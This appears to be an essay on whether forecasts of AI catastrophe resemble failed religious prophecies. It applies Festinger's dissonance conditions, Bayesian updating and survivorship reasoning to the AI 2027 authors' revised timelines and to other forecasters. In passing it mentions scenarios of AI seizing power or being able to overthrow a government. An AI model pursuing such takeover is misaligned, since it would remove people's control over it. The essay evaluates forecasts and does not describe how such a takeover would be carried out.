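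*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay, puts 95 per cent on the parallel with apocalyptic religion being real and concludes that it should lower the credibility of AI doom, but its author is uncertain by how much. That depends on how much more often false warnings sound religious than true ones do. If someone gives AI catastrophe a 20 per cent chance, and false warnings sound religious twice as often as true ones, the odds against catastrophe double from 4:1 to 8:1 and the chance falls to 11 per cent. If both kinds sound religious equally often, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Nobody has measured the ratio, but warnings about real dangers can sound apocalyptic too, as people's fears of nuclear war did in 1960.

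The comparison with apocalyptic groups is also looser than the word "doomer" suggests, because a researcher who fears that AI will seize power need not dislike having a body or hope to leave it. Miller and Camping published their arithmetic for anyone to check, so the usual defence, that AI researchers reason from evidence while prophets rely on revelation, is too simple. But nobody could test, before the predicted date, whether a day in the Bible stood for a year or a thousand years. AI forecasters extend measurements that other people can repeat, such as the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. This helps them forecast capabilities, but it helps much less with the step from a very capable AI to a human catastrophe, for which there is no series of measurements to extend.

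### "They have always been wrong"

A blunter argument is based on the record of past predictions rather than on the resemblance to apocalyptic groups. Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have seldom been followed by the apocalypses they describe. algon33 reports in *The doomers were right* that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent sceptic about its dangers, has likened the fear of AI to old fears about coffee.

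Most of the 200 claims on the Wikipedia list came from readers of scripture, and their failures are strong evidence that people can't use scripture to predict the date of the end. After 200 failures and no successes, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next claim succeeds at 1 in 202, or about half a per cent. That estimate would apply to warnings about AI if they came from the same source, but the failures are weak evidence about forecasts that people reach by another method.

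The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral party, has answered the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He writes that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, so a list of false alarms proves nothing unless it is compared with an equally fair list of dangers that people ignored. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake when it retells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander is less convincing when he says that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Many people saw the war coming, but hardly anyone predicted the two diseases, so they are evidence that catastrophes happen but give no reason to listen to people who forecast them.

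Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* has a better reply, about a patient who insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, so the patient dismisses the doctor's warnings, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The warning was reasonable every time, because some dose must be fatal and each one was larger than the last. Alexander contrasts this with a pundit who announces before every election that the winner will become a dictator, although nothing makes the danger grow between elections. The two sides disagree about whether AI is more like the drug or the election. Its capabilities do keep growing, but nobody has shown that they would become catastrophic at some level.

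The argument from past failures has a further weakness when the prophecy is of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true. This is survivorship bias again, applied to the species instead of the sect. If 1,000 planets each ran a 50 per cent risk of extinction and another 1,000 each ran a 1 per cent risk, about 500 of the first group and 990 of the second would still have inhabitants afterwards. Historians on all of them would report that prophecies of extinction had always failed, whichever risk their planet had run.

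The record may still be worth something. Of the 1,490 planets with living historians, 990 are safe, so a historian who started with no idea which kind he lived on could reasonably put the chance that his was safe at about 66 per cent. Philosophers dispute whether he may count his own survival as evidence in this way. John Leslie's example of a man facing a firing squad suggests that he may. If all the marksmen miss, the man should wonder why, even though he could not have wondered if they had hit him.

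The answer also applies to very few of the forecasts on record. The disasters that Jensen, Ehrlich and Camping forecast would all have left plenty of witnesses, though only for five months in Camping's case. The arrival of AGI, if it comes, will also leave plenty of witnesses, at least at first.

### The five conditions

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected doubling down only where five conditions were met together, and AI forecasters meet them unevenly.

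Some forecasters clearly have deep conviction and have acted on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper report, says that he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk, though OpenAI later let him keep them. He puts the chance of catastrophe on the present course at about 70 per cent. Most of his colleagues are less sure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people who follow AI closely, in which three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 15 per cent is worried but doesn't expect a catastrophe, so the theory doesn't apply to him if none happens.

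Commitment that is hard to undo is rarer. Researchers have changed careers, given up salaries and put their names to alarming forecasts. But Kokotajlo's resignation committed him to the view that OpenAI was behaving dangerously, not to a particular year for AGI, and it would make as much sense if AGI arrived in 2035. Selling a house because the world would end in 1975 made sense only if the world ended that year. The AI Futures Project also plans to publish new forecasts every quarter, so changing its numbers is routine rather than humiliating.

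*AI 2027* meets the third condition, a specific prediction, better than most forecasts do. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were trying to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a definite hypothesis to work with, even if it is unlikely. The scenario is specific about revenue, test scores and computing power, whereas a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe has no date.

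The fourth condition, an undeniable failure, has hardly happened yet. A few people named years that have now passed. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ran out in 2023, but he had also said only that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so the forecast had not clearly failed by then. Around 1999, when he was about twenty, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. He disowned his writings of that period well before 2010, so the year passed without testing anyone's belief. He still expected a disaster, but he came to see AI as its cause rather than as the way to prevent it.

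A clearer test will come soon, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted something like AGI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, expected events to clearly falsify this prediction by the middle of that year. Redwood also noted that some of Anthropic's statements sound as if it considers this outcome more likely than not, while others do not. Anthropic may therefore find a failed prediction easier to deny than Redwood supposed.

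These forecasters meet the fifth condition, support from fellow believers, more fully than any other, since many of them work, argue and socialize with one another.

Most forecasters of AI catastrophe don't meet two or three of the conditions, so Festinger's 1956 theory makes no prediction about them. They could still be stubborn, as Tetlock's political experts were without meeting most of the conditions, so Tetlock's test suits them better than Festinger's. His test is based on the odds a person gave beforehand and how far they changed their mind afterwards.

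### How far a quiet year should move anyone

Take someone who is evenly split between two models. The first gives AI catastrophe a 20 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date, and the second gives it 2 per cent. The date passes and nothing happens. The first model had left an 80 per cent chance of that, and the second 98 per cent, so by Bayes' rule:

belief in the first model = (0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.98) = 0.40 ÷ 0.89 = 0.45

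A person who reasons perfectly should lower their confidence from 50 per cent to 45. A mocking neighbour would see a believer who had learned nothing. The change is even smaller in Alexander's own example. If one theory gives a 2 per cent chance of disaster on each of three occasions and the other gives none, three escapes should lower someone's confidence in the first theory only from 50 per cent to 48.5.

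The result differs for a forecaster who claimed more. In the table, the rival model stays at 2 per cent and every case starts from an even split.

| Chance the alarming model gave for each period | Belief in it after one quiet period | After five quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 27% |
| 50% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | Almost 0 |

Camping belongs below the last row of the table. A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent belongs in the first row. If he keeps working on the problem after a quiet period, that is not a sign of dissonance unless he is as confident after the fifth such period as he was at the start, or will not say what his odds were.

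In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless somebody slows things down, according to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If November 2027 comes without it, someone who had given equal weight to Christiano's estimate and a sceptic's estimate of 2 per cent should still give Christiano's about 40 per cent of the weight. The failure of even so startling a forecast would therefore be weak grounds for dismissing his view.

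### What the AI 2027 authors did

The fullest record of AI forecasters changing their minds comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for AGI, meaning the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. The last row is based on AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which they moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

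| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When newspapers reported in the winter of 2025–26 that the group had pushed back its date for the end of the world, Kokotajlo and his co-authors complained that they had never been confident of 2027. They had considered it the single most likely year (their mode), but their median estimates were later. They added a note saying so to the scenario in November 2025, after AI progress had fallen behind its timeline. A clarification made after a miss deserves suspicion, but Kokotajlo's statement in April 2025 that his median had moved to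 2028 supports this one. Many readers of a scenario called *AI 2027* must still have taken the date as a firmer prediction, as many Jehovah's Witnesses expected Armageddon in 1975 although their magazines never quite promised it.

AI Futures Project then graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that the things it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent on a well-known test of software repair by the middle of 2025, and the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, a little above the $18 billion predicted. The group also reported an error in a graph published with the scenario. It chose the less flattering of two ways to average the results, which people defending a failed prophecy do not usually do. The other method would have given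 75 or 84 per cent, but the group judged it a worse indicator because it depended too heavily on forecasts about computing power.

After the slow year of 2025, both men moved their dates later and said by how much. If dissonance theory applied to them, they would have insisted on 2027. But Jensen and Camping also postponed their dates, so postponement alone doesn't distinguish a forecaster from a failed prophet. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away three years later. A receding date can be consistent, because someone who gives AGI a 13 per cent chance of arriving in each remaining year will always put the median about five years away. He should gradually lose trust in the 13 per cent, though, as years pass without AGI.

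In April 2026 they moved the other way, partly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Another reason was that some company researchers whom they respect had predicted very early automation and were "doubling down" on it. They gave this slight weight as evidence, because if nobody inside the companies expected automation soon, that would be a good reason to doubt it. They may be right, but Festinger also expected people who were wrong to keep insisting on their beliefs after a prediction failed.

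By August the AI Futures Project put the real pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. Part of that improvement came from no longer counting the old predictions for mid-2025, including the missed test score. The project conceded that its section on China in mid-2026 looked like a miss. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, but it wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey question, because AI did seem much more prominent. Tetlock's experts defended their failed forecasts in similar ways. The project also announced that its future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption makes the forecasts clearer but also harder to prove wrong, because nobody can score them if a government or a company slows the work down.

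### November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that progress at Anthropic was running at roughly twice its historical pace. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took the report to imply that help from AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over its entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Lifland's previous median for that milestone was about 2030.

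This was a failed forecast too, though what happened was more alarming than predicted. Less than three months earlier, the boldest version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4 per cent. If a rival model had put it at 20 per cent, someone who had thought the two models equally likely to be right should now give the group's model at most a 17 per cent chance (0.04 ÷ 0.24). The group accepted that its model had gone wrong and looked for reasons, without reaching strong conclusions. One of its new forecasts nevertheless keeps the old model and discards every simulated future in which the acceleration did not happen. That is a legitimate way to work out what the model now implies, but it doesn't lower confidence in the model for having given the acceleration such a low probability. The group also used several simpler methods,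 which mostly gave dates between the summer of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", although the phrase "After All" in the title of their update could suggest that they were glad to return to the year they had made famous. Commitment to that year might explain some of his shift, but it explains Lifland's less well, because the median Lifland had published beside the scenario was 2031.

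The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but thought that people should have made most of them months before, and that some were now going too far. There is something in the first complaint. A forecaster who makes full use of his evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way he will move next, yet from 2021 to April 2025 every recorded change in Lifland's median was towards an earlier date. A run like that suggests he was taking in each piece of news a little at a time, which was the commonest fault among Tetlock's experts. (He did suggest reasons for the steps, though for two of them, both in 2024, he wrote that he had partly forgotten why he moved.)

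The evidence for the latest change is also weak relative to its effect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. OpenAI then published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

### Sceptics and other forecasters

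People who expected slow progress have also made failed predictions, and the same test applies to them. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an online essay, remembers an argument that circulated between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, which nobody could pay, so unless AGI came first, an "AI winter" of falling investment would follow. Neither AGI nor the winter had arrived by 2025. Both optimists and pessimists had relied on the 3.4-month figure, but the doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months.

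In 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He had given that outcome almost no chance, so his confidence in the reasoning behind his prediction should have dropped a lot. No event has settled his wider claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he still defends it. When Christ did not visibly return, the Sabbath-keeping Adventists likewise gave up that part of their prediction and kept the theory behind it. A scientist should also keep a theory after giving up a failed example, if the theory has other support.

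Surveys suggest that experts in general make the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI specialists and people with a proven record in forecasting, has found that both groups underestimated AI's progress on standard tests. People worried about AI have underestimated it too. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published an influential forecast in 2020 that assumed AI training methods would become 30 per cent more efficient each year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that puts the true figure at 200 per cent.

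Epoch AI's survey is the best test of a whole group because it collected forecasts for 2025 and then scored them. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. On five technical tests, their median forecast was almost exactly right twice, somewhat too high once and too low twice. They expected the leading AI companies' annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical danger to "high", and it did. They thought 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

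A group of people who mostly fear AI did not overestimate its progress over one year, though they wrongly expected everybody else to come to share their concern. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them sooner, and if anything slightly better. The year's results therefore gave neither group much reason to change its timelines, and people who kept theirs weren't being stubborn.

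An outside grading of another forecast is also inconclusive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, leaves two open, and calls two too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, his prediction that freely available models would fade. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

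Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has a longer series. In 2020 Lifland forecast there that "weakly general" AI would arrive in 2041. The site's median forecasts for general AI have since moved years earlier. People join and leave the site all the time, so if those who expect AI soon are keener to forecast it, the medians could move without anyone changing their mind.

### Friends, money and forecasts that cannot fail

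The religious comparison fits the forecasters' community better than their beliefs. Mother Jones calls the field "a small world" and mentions that Cotra and Christiano, two of the most alarming voices of November 2026, are married. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Lifland has made a rare admission of how such ties can affect forecasts. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought the field attracted people who held them. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, at least partly, he thinks, because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. He probably couldn't tell whether he was learning from what they knew or conforming to their views.

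People also have money and careers tied to these predictions. Salon (2024) describes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, as one of the largest backers of the movements most worried about AI. It also argues that people like him did more than anyone to start the race they fear. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, quoted by Religion News Service, say that many so-called doomers built their careers on developing AI and still think it is a net good. Geraci says in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* that nobody earned much from such predictions twenty years ago, whereas today the head of an AI company has a financial reason to say that AGI is near.

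These incentives are real, but they don't all encourage alarm. A researcher whose salary depends on the danger has a reason to keep believing in it. A company gains if investors think its product will be powerful, but loses if regulators think it will be lethal. Kokotajlo's shares gave him a reason to keep quiet. METR takes no money from the AI companies, but it works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's discretion, and one co-author of its report received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. Outsiders are therefore taking a lot on trust from people who know one another well, though none of this shows that the report is wrong. Cotra herself has called for far more and far better concrete evidence.

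Forecasts of AI catastrophe most resemble failed prophecy when nothing could refute them. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the *AI 2027* grading observed that claims about whether an AI shares human values are "essentially unfalsifiable at the prediction stage", since they can be graded only when something goes badly wrong. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe is nearly as hard to refute. It depends on superintelligence arriving first, so years without superintelligence don't count against it. And if governments act on the warning and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster can say that the warning worked. He may be right, as a doctor may be right that a vaccine prevented an epidemic, but Dorothy Martin explained the missing flood in the same way in her Christmas message. Forecasters can avoid her position by saying beforehand which precautions would be enough and how much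 they would lower the risk. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have gone some way towards this by publishing a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### The same forecasters, before and after

No published study seems to have followed a group of AI forecasters through a failed forecast and compared each person's beliefs before and after. Kokotajlo and Lifland's table comes closest, but it covers two people, who both make their living from the subject and have not left it. They compiled the table themselves and had to guess at some of the early entries. The 2070 entry for Kokotajlo, for instance, is his colleague's interpretation of a 2018 statement that gave a 30 per cent chance by 2040. The Epoch AI survey asked for forecasts at the start of one year and reports how the group did, but not what each respondent concluded. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel repeatedly,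 which would make the comparison possible, but its members are AI experts in general, few of whom have risked anything on a prediction of catastrophe.

Some researchers must have stopped believing in short timelines or in catastrophe and left the field, and others presumably joined because of *AI 2027* or the news of 2026. Nobody has counted either group or asked them why. If doubters leave quietly, the growing alarm that journalists noticed in November 2026 could reflect departures as well as the evidence, although public revisions by Lifland and his colleagues show that at least some of it came from individuals changing their minds. A survey could test this by recording the odds that a few hundred named forecasters give for 2027 and 2028, then questioning all of them again in 2029, including those who have changed jobs.
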